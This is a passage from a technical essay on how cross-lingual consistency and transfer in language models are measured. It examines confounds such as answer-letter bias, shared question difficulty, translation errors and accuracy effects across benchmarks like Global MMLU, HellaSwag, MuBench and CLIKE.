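Another control is to group the questions by difficulty, using other models' answers, and calculate the baseline within each group. The surplus would vanish for the imagined model above, because its successes are independent among the easy questions and among the hard ones. With real questions, a few broad groups would remove only part of the effect of difficulty.

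Fleiss's kappa and the phi coefficient correct for overall accuracy, but both still rise when some questions are easy in every language, even if the model has learned each language separately.

### A preference for one letter

The scoring method also creates overlap. Translated versions of a benchmark usually keep the options in the same order, so a model biased towards A when its confidence is low will choose the same option in English and Swahili.

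Suppose a model knows the answers to half the questions in English and, independently, to half in Swahili. The correct answer is equally often A, B, C or D. When the model doesn't know an answer, it ranks the options either at random or in the order A, B, C, D. When it does know, it puts the correct option first and ranks the other three in the same way.

| Score | Random ranking when unsure | A, B, C, D when unsure |
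| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in each language | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Positive transfer | 62.5% | 70% |
| Negative transfer | 12.5% | 50% |
| Top-1 agreement | 44% | 63% |
| Spearman consistency | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Accuracy is identical, so an ordinary results table would not show the difference. Positive transfer rises by less than 8 points, but negative transfer quadruples and the Spearman score rises from 0.15 to 0.75. The Spearman score is distorted most because the letter order also determines how the model ranks the options it rejects.

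A real model's preference for one letter is likely to be weaker than this and may differ between languages. But Qwen 2.5 3B's negative transfer is far enough above its baseline that even a moderate preference could explain part of it. Counting how often each letter appears among the shared mistakes would be a quick way to check. If A were the shared wrong answer half the time, and correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters, a preference for A would be the likely explanation.

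Shuffling the options separately for each language removes the problem. A model that favours option A will then often favour different answers in English and Swahili, and the values in the right-hand column of the table would fall back to those in the left-hand column. Using one new order for all languages would not help, because A would still stand for the same answer in every language.

A more thorough version presents each question four times in each language, rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter, and averages the probabilities. This largely cancels letter preference and gives a steadier ranking, but takes four times as much compute. Scoring the text of the options instead of their letters also avoids letter preference, but the model may then favour options with common words or phrases.

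Shuffling does nothing about shared difficulty. An easy question stays easy in any order, and a tempting wrong answer stays tempting.

### Larger models

These effects complicate any claim about model size. Larger models usually answer more questions correctly, which by itself raises positive transfer. Suppose a small model is right 50% of the time in both English and Swahili, a large one is right 80% of the time in both, and the phi coefficient is 0.3 for each. Positive transfer is 65% for the small model and 86% for the large one, although correctness in the two languages is no more strongly correlated. The baseline for negative transfer also falls from 17% to 7%, so a larger model may seem less likely to repeat its English mistakes in Swahili only because it makes fewer mistakes overall.

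Improvement in English can also lower positive transfer. Suppose a weak model correctly answers the 500 easiest questions in English and 400 of those in Swahili. Its positive transfer is 80%. A better model also correctly answers 300 harder questions in English. In Swahili, it gets 420 of the first 500 and 130 of the other 300 right, so its positive transfer is only 69%. The better model scores lower because its English successes include harder questions, even though it is at least as good as the weak model on every group of questions.

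Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of existing measures in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, arguing that they mix improvements in transfer with general improvements in the source language. They propose a Hardness Adjusted Transfer score and apply it to twenty models on three multilingual benchmarks. They find that transfer in small models is not "broken" and that it improves more slowly with size than they expected, though newer models transfer clearly better than older ones. Much of a small model's poor performance in other languages may therefore be due to its being weaker in general.

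*What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) reports a more positive result for size, with models answering more similarly across languages as they grow larger and more accurate. It compares their answers in 20 languages on 47 MMLU subjects using κp, an agreement score that adjusts for accuracy and also compares the mistakes. Because of this adjustment, the trend should not simply reflect more correct answers. However, the adjustment doesn't remove the effects of shared difficulty or a preference for certain answer letters, and either could change with size.

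Lim and colleagues reach a different conclusion by analyzing hidden states, the vectors a model computes at each layer. They argue that larger models process each language more separately, which makes it harder to use knowledge from other languages, but that these models are still better at retrieving what they learned in each language.

If a large model learns more facts separately in each language, its answers can agree more across languages and all the scores in this section can rise, even though it shares less internally than a smaller model. Greater consistency isn't always an improvement. When Lim and colleagues pushed the largest Qwen model towards English processing, there were signs that it became more consistent with English but less accurate on mMMLU and mHellaSwag.

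### Scripts and low-resource languages

Several studies find that models' answers agree more between languages with the same script. *Found in Translation* (2025) compares free-form replies after translating them, and finds that models are most consistent in Latin-script languages and less consistent in Indic-script ones. Replies in low-resource language families also agree less with English. Ifergan and colleagues call script similarity a dominant factor in whether a model shares knowledge between languages. They also warn that high consistency does not necessarily mean a shared representation, particularly between languages with different scripts.

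Lim and colleagues' models did poorly in Swahili and Yoruba, although both languages use the Latin alphabet, as English does. A shared alphabet evidently isn't enough when there is little training text. *Found in Translation* also reports that models are more consistent in languages their training data covers. The difference is large for the Aya models and smaller for Google's Gemini.

Script, language family and amount of text are hard to separate on mMMLU. Nine of its 15 languages use the Latin alphabet, and six of those are Western European languages with a lot of text online. The other three are Indonesian, Swahili and Yoruba. If a model's answers in French match its English answers more often than its Yoruba answers do, the reason could be language family, shared vocabulary, quantity of text or higher accuracy in French.

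Belebele includes Hindi in both Devanagari and Latin script, which allows a cleaner comparison because the two versions share the same grammar and language family. If script similarity were decisive, a model's answers on the Latin-script version should agree more with its English answers. The amount of text still differs between the two, because most published Hindi is in Devanagari.

Low scores in Swahili or Yoruba are also harder to interpret than high scores. Suppose a model stores all its facts in a form that every language can use, but understands only 30% of the questions in Swahili. It gives its English answer to those and guesses on the rest. With an English accuracy of 80%, its Swahili accuracy would be 41.5% and its positive transfer from English 47.5%, only 6 points above the baseline. Its Spearman consistency would be 0.3. These scores could be mistaken for evidence of very little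 sharing, even though every Swahili answer that wasn't a guess came from knowledge the model shares with English.

The imagined model with easy and hard questions shared nothing between languages but still beat its baseline by 18 points. The size of the surplus is therefore a poor measure of how much a model shares, unless we also know how well it understands the questions. We could estimate its understanding by having it translate each Swahili question into English before answering. If it translates a question accurately and answers the English version correctly but still fails on the Swahili one, poor comprehension is an unlikely explanation, and it becomes more plausible that the model failed to retrieve the stored fact from Swahili.

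## Global MMLU: translation errors and culture-bound questions

When a model answers a question correctly in English but wrongly in Icelandic, a translation error may be the cause. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir et al., 2026) gives an example from the Icelandic version of Belebele, where the correct option, the country Turkey, is translated as *kalkúnn* (the bird) instead of *Tyrkland*. A model that processes Icelandic well could reasonably reject this option.

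To see the effect on the scores, suppose a model picks the same option in English and Icelandic on all 1,000 questions of a test, and 800 of its answers are correct. Then replace the Icelandic version with one that mistranslates the correct option in some questions. The model picks a different option wherever this spoils an answer it had right:

| Score | No errors | 50 questions mistranslated | 200 questions mistranslated |
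| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy in Icelandic | 80% | 76% | 64% |
| Positive transfer from English | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Top-1 agreement | 100% | 96% | 84% |

The model is the same in all three columns, and everything it knows in English is still available to it in Icelandic.

Translation errors can also hide inconsistency. In one Icelandic translation of a school science test, a question still contains the English words "bi-flagellate autotroph". A model with poor Icelandic may recognise these words and give the same answer as it does in English, which makes it look more consistent than it would with a proper translation.

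### How people checked the translations

For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) put together a version of MMLU in 42 languages, with a record of which questions depend on cultural knowledge. They first ran the English test through Google Translate. It came closer to human translations than GPT-3.5-turbo did, and they also wanted to avoid text written by a language model, since models tend to favour their own output. People then corrected part of the result, and for ten languages the team used OpenAI's MMMLU instead:

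| Translation | Languages |
| --- | --- |
| Google Translate, with edits by paid professionals | Arabic, French, Hindi, Spanish |
| Professional human translation (MMMLU) | Bengali, Chinese, German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Swahili, Yoruba |
| Google Translate, with edits by volunteers | Amharic, Czech, Malay, Persian, Romanian, Russian, Sinhala, Telugu, Turkish, Ukrainian, Vietnamese |
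| Google Translate only | 16 others, including Dutch, Greek, Hausa and Polish |

The editors saw each English question beside its translation and corrected the translation if it missed the intended meaning. Professionals edited an average of 789 questions per language, and volunteers edited an average of 362. Singh and colleagues caution that this difference probably reflects the time and resources each group had, so it doesn't show which translations were worse.

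The full test has 14,042 questions, so even 789 edits cover less than 6% of it. A score on the full test in Arabic may therefore depend mostly on unedited machine translation. The smaller Global-MMLU Lite is safer for comparing languages. It has 400 questions per language and originally included only languages with human translations or edits throughout.

How much editing a machine translation needs depends on the test. For *P-MMEVAL*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) had professionals review translations by GPT-4o. The reviewers changed 26% of the MMLU questions in Thai and 13.5% in French, but 82.5% of the HellaSwag items in Japanese. Some of these changes adapted vocabulary to local usage, so the figures overstate the error rate. The most common errors were mistranslated names and inconsistent terminology.

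Models don't always score higher on human translations than on machine translations. Singh and colleagues compared the two on culture-dependent questions in French, Korean and Yoruba. Models generally did better on the human translation in French, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did clearly better on the machine translation in Yoruba. The researchers suggest that much of the Yoruba text in these models' training data was machine-translated. If so, a machine-translated test could make a model look more consistent between English and Yoruba than it is on questions written by Yoruba speakers.

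### Questions that depend on culture

About 200 professional and volunteer annotators read a sample of the English questions, 50 from each of the 57 subjects. They marked a question if answering it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect. At least three people saw each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it.

By this standard, 792 of the 2,850 sampled questions (28%) were culture-sensitive. The team calls the other 2,058 culture-agnostic. The sample gives every subject equal weight, but the full test has many more questions in some subjects than in others, so its share of culture-sensitive questions may differ. In the humanities, 68% of the sampled questions were culture-sensitive, compared with 2% (23 of 950) in science, technology and mathematics. Every sampled question in the subject Moral Scenarios was culture-sensitive, because the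 instructions refer to moral standards in the US.

Among these questions, those tied to a single region were mostly about North America (64.5%) or Europe (20.4%). Of those tied to a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 4% about South Asian culture and 1.1% about African culture. Nearly three quarters of the questions about Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

A question about American law in a Swahili test is a poor measure of what Swahili speakers need from a model. But little Swahili text discusses American law, so a correct answer is fairly good evidence that the model used something it learned in another language. A correct answer to a chemistry question is weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the chemistry from Swahili textbooks.

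Culture-sensitive questions are probably also more likely to be mistranslated, since they contain many names and institutions that may have no equivalent in the target language. If a translator left "in the US" out of a moral question, the correct answer might change. Whether models should answer such questions the same way in every language is a separate issue.

### Changes in model rankings

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models in each language on the whole sample, then again on each subset. On the culture-agnostic questions, an average of 3.4 models per language changed rank, moving 3.7 places in total. On the culture-sensitive questions, an average of 5.7 models changed rank, moving 7.3 places in total. For example, Qwen2.5 7B fell three places in French, German and Spanish.

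The researchers conclude that culture-sensitive questions distort rankings, which is probably true to some extent, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. The culture-agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample that sets the original ranking, so their ranking was bound to resemble it. The culture-sensitive subset is also smaller, with 792 questions compared with 2,058, which makes its scores noisier. For a model with 60% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.7 points on the smaller subset and 1.1 on the larger. Models with nearly equal scores will therefore swap places more often on the smaller subset, whatever the questions are about.

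The subsets also differ in subject. Humanities make up 56% of the culture-sensitive questions and 10% of the others, while science, technology and mathematics make up 3% of the culture-sensitive questions and 45% of the others. A model that is good at history and bad at mathematics would do better on the culture-sensitive questions even without particular cultural knowledge. Average accuracy was higher on the culture-sensitive questions, which the researchers attribute to the mix of subjects. But on Global-MMLU Lite, which has 200 questions of each kind per language, the models they tested did worse on the culture-sensitive half.

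A fairer test would draw many random sets of 792 questions with the same mix of subjects as the culture-sensitive subset, as far as the sample allows, and count the rank changes on each. The rank changes on the culture-sensitive subset would point to culture only if there were more of them than on the random sets.

### HellaSwag's faults

Of the three benchmarks used by Lim and colleagues, mHellaSwag seems to have the most serious problems, and some of them were already in the English original. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, first released as *What the HellaSwag?* and unrelated to the Icelandic study with the same main title, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label faults in all 10,042 questions of the public test set. They checked a sample against the judgments of two sets of human annotators, and the model agreed with people about as well as people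 agreed with each other. These were some of the results:

| Fault | Share of questions |
| --- | --- |
| Utterly implausible wrong endings | 85.1% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in wrong endings | 68.6% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the opening text | 30.9% |
| Grammar mistakes or typos in the correct ending | 24.1% |
| More than one correct ending | 8.0% |
| Another ending better than the official answer | 1.1% |

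Many wrong endings are so bad that a model can rule them out without knowing the scene. Deleting the opening text or replacing it with the filler text "Lorem ipsum" left about 68% of the models' choices unchanged. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the correct ending about 70% of the time when shown only the four endings, and about 92% of the time when also shown the opening text.

Some of the clues, such as the length of an ending, survive translation and can therefore affect consistency scores. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% of the time when it wasn't. The longest ending in English will usually be the longest in Spanish too, so a model could choose the same ending in both languages because of its length, and the score would count this as agreement about what happens next.

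Machine translation then adds errors that differ between languages. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) examined tests that DeepL had translated into 20 European languages. Three language models checked each item for translation errors, and an item counted as clean if at least two of them found none. Only 19.3% of the HellaSwag items were clean, compared with 66.3% for MMLU. Most of the mistranslations in HellaSwag impaired the meaning, though the models may sometimes have counted nonsense in the original English as a translation error.

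In 327 of HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, at least one of the 20 translations also had an empty answer option. The options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL seems to have had trouble translating.

The older ChatGPT translation by the Oregon group is probably not much cleaner. Thellmann and colleagues used an automatic quality measure to compare the DeepL and ChatGPT translations of HellaSwag in ten languages. DeepL scored higher in six languages and ChatGPT in three, and they tied in Italian. Three native-speaking linguists checked 250 items of a machine-translated Icelandic HellaSwag, and none marked any item as valid. Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend discarding that version.

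Faults in the English original usually appear in every translation, so they tend to make a model's answers more alike across languages. Translation errors affect only one or a few languages and tend to make the answers differ. A model's consistency score on mHellaSwag may therefore be raised by faults in the original and lowered by translation errors, and these effects won't necessarily cancel out.

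### The Icelandic version of Belebele

Ingimundarson and colleagues checked 90 of the 900 Icelandic questions in Belebele and rated surprisingly few of them as free of errors. Bandarkar and colleagues say that Belebele's translators worked without machine translation, which should make the benchmark much less affected by translation errors. But Ingimundarson and colleagues believe that the translators used machine translation for at least some of the text, because it confuses the country Turkey with the bird, a mistake that no one fluent in both languages would make.

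This evidence covers only one of Belebele's 122 language variants, and many of the errors may be in spelling or style, which may not change a model's answer. Still, it suggests that native speakers should check the translations in smaller languages before anyone treats a low score as a failure of the model.

### Finding the faulty questions

An evaluator who doesn't speak the language can start looking for translation errors with back-translation. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (2024) applies this to MMLU questions that a model answers correctly in English but wrongly in Spanish. A program translates the Spanish question back into English, and the model answers it again. If the model is still wrong, the translation is the likely cause. If it is right, the translation probably kept the meaning, and the problem is more likely to be the model's Spanish.

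Back-translation can miss errors, though. The Icelandic *kalkúnn* (the bird) would come back into English as "turkey", and the model would probably take it for the country and answer correctly. Translating into German instead would expose the error, because German has different words for the bird (*Truthahn*) and the country (*Türkei*). The second translation can also introduce errors, so a changed answer is only a reason to check the translation more closely.

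Another way to find translation errors is to look for questions that several strong models answer correctly in English and wrongly in one other language. If five models each missed 10% of well-translated questions, and their errors were independent, all five would miss the same question only once in 100,000. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true rate is higher. But if all five choose the same wrong option in Icelandic and the correct one in every other language, there is strong reason to suspect an error in the Icelandic text.

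*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic model, reports a broader check. For each of its Arabic benchmarks, judges examined every question that at least one of the strongest models got wrong. The check removed 3,634 of 69,168 questions, or 5.3%. For about half of these, at least two judges thought the official answer was wrong. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks.

Screening by wrong answers removes only questions that models miss, so scores rise even if some of those questions were fine. A native speaker should therefore confirm each fault and also check a random sample of the questions that all models got right. Evaluators who compare languages should drop a faulty question from every language, including English, so that all scores cover the same questions.

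Testing a strong model can also show that a translation is good enough. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) asked models whether proposed answers to Global-MMLU Lite questions were correct. In 8.25% of cases in low-resource languages, Jev, a model that outputs only the probabilities of possible verdicts, accepted a wrong answer that it had rejected in English. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 did so in 1.03% of cases. Both models read the same translations, so bad translation can't explain most of Jev's extra errors in these languages.

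### Current scores and the ceiling effect

The best models now score almost as well in many languages as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives these scores on Global MMLU, with each model's result in English set to 100%:

| Language | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 98.1% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
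| German | 97.4% | 98.5% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Chinese | 97.7% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Arabic | 96.6% | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Hindi | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

The models ran at their highest reasoning effort. The scores leave out questions that went unanswered or that safety filters blocked, up to 1.7% of the total. Fable 5.2's gap to English is smaller than that in all of these languages, so its small differences between languages may not mean much, but Haiku 5.5's 13% gap in Yoruba is clearly real.

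These percentages give an upper limit on positive transfer from English, not its actual value. For Yoruba, the limit is accuracy in Yoruba divided by accuracy in English, as long as both scores cover the same questions. Haiku 5.5's positive transfer to Yoruba is therefore at most about 87%. The lowest possible value depends on its English accuracy, which a relative score leaves out.

For absolute accuracy, LLM Stats, a site that collects published results, lists 92.7% as the top score on MMMLU, for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. At this level, positive transfer has very little room to vary. With 93% accuracy in English and 90% in the target language, the limits given in the previous section become

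(0.93 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.93 ≤ tr+ ≤ 0.90 / 0.93,

or 0.89 to 0.97. Unrelated successes would give 0.90, close to the bottom of the range. For a weaker model, with accuracies of 60% and 50%, positive transfer could be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.83. A score of 95% therefore sounds impressive, but two models with 93% and 90% accuracy could differ greatly in how much they share between languages and still be at most 8 points apart.

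Top-1 agreement can vary slightly more, from 83% to 97% in the same example. Liu, Fan and Fu report a similar kind of agreement for GPT-6.1, whose verdicts on proposed answers matched its English verdicts 97.8% of the time across 22 languages. Its verdicts were about 96% accurate overall, so agreement would have been about 92.5% even if its errors in English and the other languages were unrelated.

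Faulty questions matter more as models improve. In the example with 93% and 90%, about 450 badly translated questions out of 14,042 could produce the whole difference in accuracy. Faulty questions can also inflate negative transfer. On Belebele's 900 questions, a model with 93% accuracy in English gives 63 wrong answers. If the official answer were wrong for 27 of those 63 questions and the model gave the true answer in both languages, those 27 answers would count as repeated mistakes, and negative transfer would be at least 43%.

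## MuBench and a 2026 test: separating agreement from accuracy

A model that answers every question correctly in every language also gives the same answer in every language. Consistency therefore tends to rise as models learn more, and a higher consistency score may only reflect higher accuracy.

Higher accuracy alone can greatly increase how often a model gives the same answer in two languages. Suppose a model's successes in English and Swahili are unrelated, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options. With 50% accuracy in each language, it gives the same answer to 33% of the questions. With 90% accuracy, it gives the same answer to 81%.

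### MuBench's measure of agreement

*MuBench* consists of 12 English tests and their GPT-4o translations into 60 other languages. GPT-4o also translated each question back into English and rated how well the translation preserved its meaning. If GPT-4o flagged a question as culturally sensitive in any language, the researchers removed it from all 61. Native speakers then rated about 2,000 samples in each of 17 languages, and scored the MMLU translations about as highly as OpenAI's human translations.

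One of the 12 tests is BMLAMA, the set of facts that Qi and colleagues built to study RankC. The MuBench team found many problems in BMLAMA's 17-language version, including answer options that did not match across languages, and retranslated it from English. Mismatched options tend to lower RankC, so some of the low scores in the 2023 study may be due to flaws in the data.

The team measured agreement with Multilingual Consistency, which is the same as top-1 agreement. They preferred it to RankC because the order of the rejected options is often irrelevant and can distort the score.

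Across the 24 models they tested, higher accuracy generally came with higher agreement. They were more interested in the exceptions, which include MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, and GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions with four options. On both tests, GPT-4o was more accurate than two of Google's Gemma models but agreed with itself less often:

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Agreement | Same wrong answer, at least |
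| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 38% | 42% | 4% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 3 27B | 19% | 53% | 34% |
| MMLU-Pro | Gemma 2 27B | 17% | 48% | 31% |
| GPQA | GPT-4o | 30% | 47% | 17% |
| GPQA | Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 74% | 46% |
| GPQA | Gemma 2 27B | 26% | 66% | 40% |

The last column follows from the other two. A model with 19% accuracy can be right in both languages on at most 19% of the questions, so if its answers match on 53%, it must give the same wrong answer in both languages on at least 34%.

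The figures don't support the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o's correct answers overlap less across languages. If GPT-4o's successes on MMLU-Pro were independent across the two languages, it would be right in both on about 15% of the questions. Its successes are probably correlated, which would make the share higher. Gemma 3 27B can be right in both languages on at most 19%. Gemma's higher agreement comes mostly from giving the same wrong answers in both languages.

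The comparison also mixes two ways of scoring. On these tests, the team scored the Gemma models by the probability they assigned to each option's text, adjusted for length, while GPT-4o had to write its answer. GPT-4o's GPQA accuracy was lower in English (27%) than its average across languages, which is odd for a model that usually does best in English. The program that checked its answers may have failed to recognise some of them.

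### High agreement at guessing-level accuracy

The first version of *MuBench* stated that agreement "signals" shared representations, even when the answers are wrong. The published version changed this to "can indicate", and the paper's results include good reasons for the more cautious wording.

Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, scored 22% on GPQA, slightly below chance, yet its answers in different languages matched 64% of the time, compared with 25% expected from unrelated guesses. All 23 open models showed the same pattern, with accuracy between 21% and 28% and agreement between 60% and 74%.

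The answer options are a more likely cause of this agreement than shared scientific knowledge, because the models show almost no such knowledge in any language. Many GPQA options are numbers, formulas or names of chemicals, which change little in translation. A model that assigns one formula a higher probability than the others, whatever the question, will pick it in both English and Swahili. Scoring the options without the questions would test this. If agreement stayed near 64%, it would depend little on the model's understanding of the questions.

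Gemma 3 1B is an even clearer case on MultiNLI, where models classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It got 33% right, the same as guessing, but its answers matched across languages 86% of the time. It probably gave nearly every pair of sentences the same label.

MultiNLI also provides the best example for the researchers' view. GPT-4o was less accurate there than Gemma 2 27B (70% against 75%), but the two had almost the same agreement across languages, about 74%. If each model's successes were unrelated across languages and its errors evenly spread across the wrong labels, agreement would be about 53% for GPT-4o and 60% for Gemma, so GPT-4o exceeds its expected agreement by more. In every language, it may apply a stricter or looser idea of "follows from" than the people who labelled the data. A shared standard would be a real link between languages,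 although a general preference for one label could also raise agreement.

The team compares pairs of languages by dividing each pair's agreement by its average accuracy. On BMLAMA, most of the highest values are for pairs within the same language family, such as Croatian and Serbian. The pattern is similar across models, which the team attributes to the training data.

Dividing agreement by accuracy doesn't remove the influence of accuracy, though. A perfect model scores 1 (100% divided by 100%), and so does a random guesser on a four-option test (25% divided by 25%). A model that always picks the same option would score about 4 (100% divided by about 25%). The ratio is therefore most misleading for languages the model handles badly.

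### P-MMEval's ratio

Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem of shared mistakes by counting only correct answers. Their cross-lingual accuracy consistency ratio takes the questions a model answers correctly in English and measures the share it also answers correctly in the target language. This is the same measure as positive transfer from English, which Lim and colleagues call tr+, but scores from the two studies aren't directly comparable because the models, questions and languages differ.

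Zhang and colleagues used the ratio to compare tasks. Code generation usually had the highest values, followed closely by mathematics and the MMLU questions. Judging whether one sentence follows from another came next, then HellaSwag, and logic puzzles were almost always last. They conclude that logical reasoning is the hardest ability to transfer.

But since the ratio has the target-language accuracy as its baseline, a hard task will usually score low even if nothing unusual happens between the languages. These are the average accuracies of Qwen2.5 72B, one of the models they tested:

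| Task | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 91% |
| Code generation | 76% |
| HellaSwag | 76% |
| Sentence pairs | 71% |
| Logic puzzles | 58% |
| MMLU | 53% |

Accuracy could explain why mathematics scores high and logic low, but not why MMLU ranks near the top, which might be due to the choice of questions. Zhang and colleagues used models of different sizes to select 200 easy and 200 hard MMLU questions. A model that got all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong in every language would have 50% accuracy and a ratio of 100%. The high ratio for MMLU may therefore reflect how they chose the questions more than how well knowledge transfers.

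A ranking of languages by transfer from English also depends partly on the language the test was originally written in. On the logic puzzles, which were originally in Chinese, the ratio from English to Chinese was often higher than to any other language. Chinese had no such lead on tests that were originally in English. Portuguese had one of the highest ratios on the English tests but a middling or low one on the Chinese puzzles.

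### Comparing answers that are equally correct

A more direct approach is to compare consistency among answers with the same level of correctness. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, a study of whether models recall more facts when they work through other languages.

The consistency test uses CLIKE, a set of general facts in 13 languages drawn from the database Wikidata. In the baseline method, the model answers directly in the language of the question. In the most thorough alternative, it works through each question in all 13 languages, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Another model judges whether each answer is correct and whether two answers to the same question agree.

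The researchers sort every pair of answers into one of three groups: both right, one right or both wrong. They calculate how often pairs in each group agree under the old method, then apply those rates to the new method's groups:

predicted consistency = sum over the groups of (old agreement rate × new share of pairs)

If the new method makes answers more alike only by making more of them correct, its observed consistency should match this prediction. Here is an example with invented figures for 1,000 pairs:

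| Group | Old pairs | Old pairs that agree | New pairs | Predicted to agree | Observed to agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 400 | 392 (98%) | 600 | 588 | 588 |
| One right | 250 | 10 (4%) | 200 | 8 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 350 | 105 (30%) | 200 | 60 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 507 | 1,000 | 656 | 701 |

A few pairs in which only one answer is right still count as agreeing, because the judge can make mistakes or accept vague answers. Consistency rises 19.4 points, from 50.7% to 70.1%. Greater accuracy predicts a rise to 65.6%, which leaves 4.5 points unexplained.

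The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test checks whether such a surplus could be due to chance. In the example, 210 of the 550 pairs with two wrong answers agree. If the method made no difference, about 76 of those 210 would come from the new method, but 105 do. The test calculates this difference within each of the three groups, adds up the results, squares the total and divides it by the variance expected from chance. The result here is about 21, and a value above 3.8 would occur less than 5% of the time by chance.

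Logistic regression estimates the size of the effect. It models the odds that two answers agree (the probability that they agree divided by the probability that they don't):

log odds of agreement = β₀ + β₁ · (one right) + β₂ · (both right) + β₃ · (new method)

Each expression in brackets is 1 if it applies and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β₃ shows how much the new method raises the log odds for pairs in the same group, assuming the effect is equal in all three groups.

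Diskind and colleagues report these results:

| Old method | New method | Old consistency | Predicted | Observed | Surplus in points | β₃ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answer | All 13 languages, with a vote | 49.8% | 68.1% | 74.1% | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| Direct answer | One language that the model chooses | 49.8% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 4.3 | 0.66 |
| Direct answer | Reasoning in the question's language | 49.8% | 56.8% | 58.5% | 1.7 | 0.23 |
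| Reasoning in the question's language | All 13 languages, with a vote | 58.5% | 69.6% | 74.1% | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Reasoning in the question's language | One language that the model chooses | 58.5% | 67.8% | 70.8% | 2.9 | 0.43 |

Working through all 13 languages raised consistency by 24.3 points. Greater accuracy accounts for about three quarters of that, and the other 6 points are beyond what accuracy explains. A β₃ of 0.89 means that, among equally correct pairs, the odds of agreement were about 2.4 times as high as with direct answers. All the results in the table are statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that exploring other languages makes models more consistent beyond its effect on accuracy.

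### Where the extra agreement comes from

Nearly all of the surplus probably comes from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Two correct answers to the same question almost always agree, and a correct answer almost never agrees with a wrong one, so agreement in these two cases can't change much. With the 13-language method, the model got about 72% of the answers right, so both answers can be wrong in at most about 28% of pairs. A 6-point surplus therefore requires the agreement rate among both-wrong pairs to be at least roughly 21 points higher than before.

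The model's mistakes thus became more alike. This has some value, because an application that gives the same wrong answer in French and Japanese is at least predictable, and a single correction may fix both. But the surplus doesn't mean that more facts became available in more languages.

The surplus could also arise without any two answers becoming more alike. In the invented example, 245 of the 350 wrong pairs disagreed under the old method. Suppose the new method corrected at least one answer in 150 of these and left all the other wrong pairs unchanged. The 105 wrong pairs that already agreed would then be 52.5% of the remaining 200, up from 30% of the original 350. That increase would produce the whole surplus of 4.5 points.

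This pattern is plausible. If a model misinterprets a question in one language, it may give a stray answer that a second attempt through another language could easily correct. A widespread misconception is more likely to persist in every language. Because the researchers tested both methods on the same questions, they could check this by looking only at pairs that were wrong under both. If those pairs agreed more often under the new method, a change in the mix of questions couldn't be the reason.

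The p-values are probably too small as well. Each fact in the CLIKE sample appears in about nine languages on average, and nine languages make 36 pairs. The tests as described treat these pairs as independent, but one unusual Japanese answer affects eight of them. Resampling whole facts instead of pairs would estimate the uncertainty better. With about 2,000 facts, a surplus of 6 points would most likely remain significant.

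Even a real surplus would be weak evidence about how the model stores facts. In the 13-language method, the French and Japanese versions of a question go through the same 13 languages before the vote. The two answers come from almost the same set of attempts, so they should agree more often whether or not the model has a shared representation of the fact. The same can happen if the model chooses one language, because it may choose Spanish for both versions of a question about Argentina.

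### Reasoning in English or in another language

The same study tested whether English is the best language to work through. In one condition, the model translated each question into English, answered it and translated the answer back. In the other, it first considered where the fact came from and then chose which language to work in. The researchers ran both conditions on CLIKE and on ECLeKTic, whose questions cover topics that have a Wikipedia article in only one of its 12 languages.

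| Method | Gain on CLIKE | Gain on ECLeKTic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning in the question's language | 7 points | 6 points |
| Reasoning in English | 12 points | 9 points |
| Reasoning in a language the model chooses | 16 points | 15 points |

The gains are measured against answering directly. Going through English helped more than staying in the question's language, but less than letting the model choose the language. For example, one question asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree. Going through English, the model answered the University of Buenos Aires. When free to choose, it picked Spanish and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

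Extra computation doesn't explain the advantage. On CLIKE, voting over 13 attempts in the question's own language reached 61% accuracy, while a single attempt in a chosen language reached 70%.

Letting the model choose its reasoning language helped even with questions asked in English. Accuracy on these was 66.5% with direct answers, 72.6% with reasoning in English and 75.5% with reasoning in a chosen language. Some facts therefore seem easier to recall when reasoning in another language. Positive transfer from English excludes these facts because it starts from the questions the model gets right in English.

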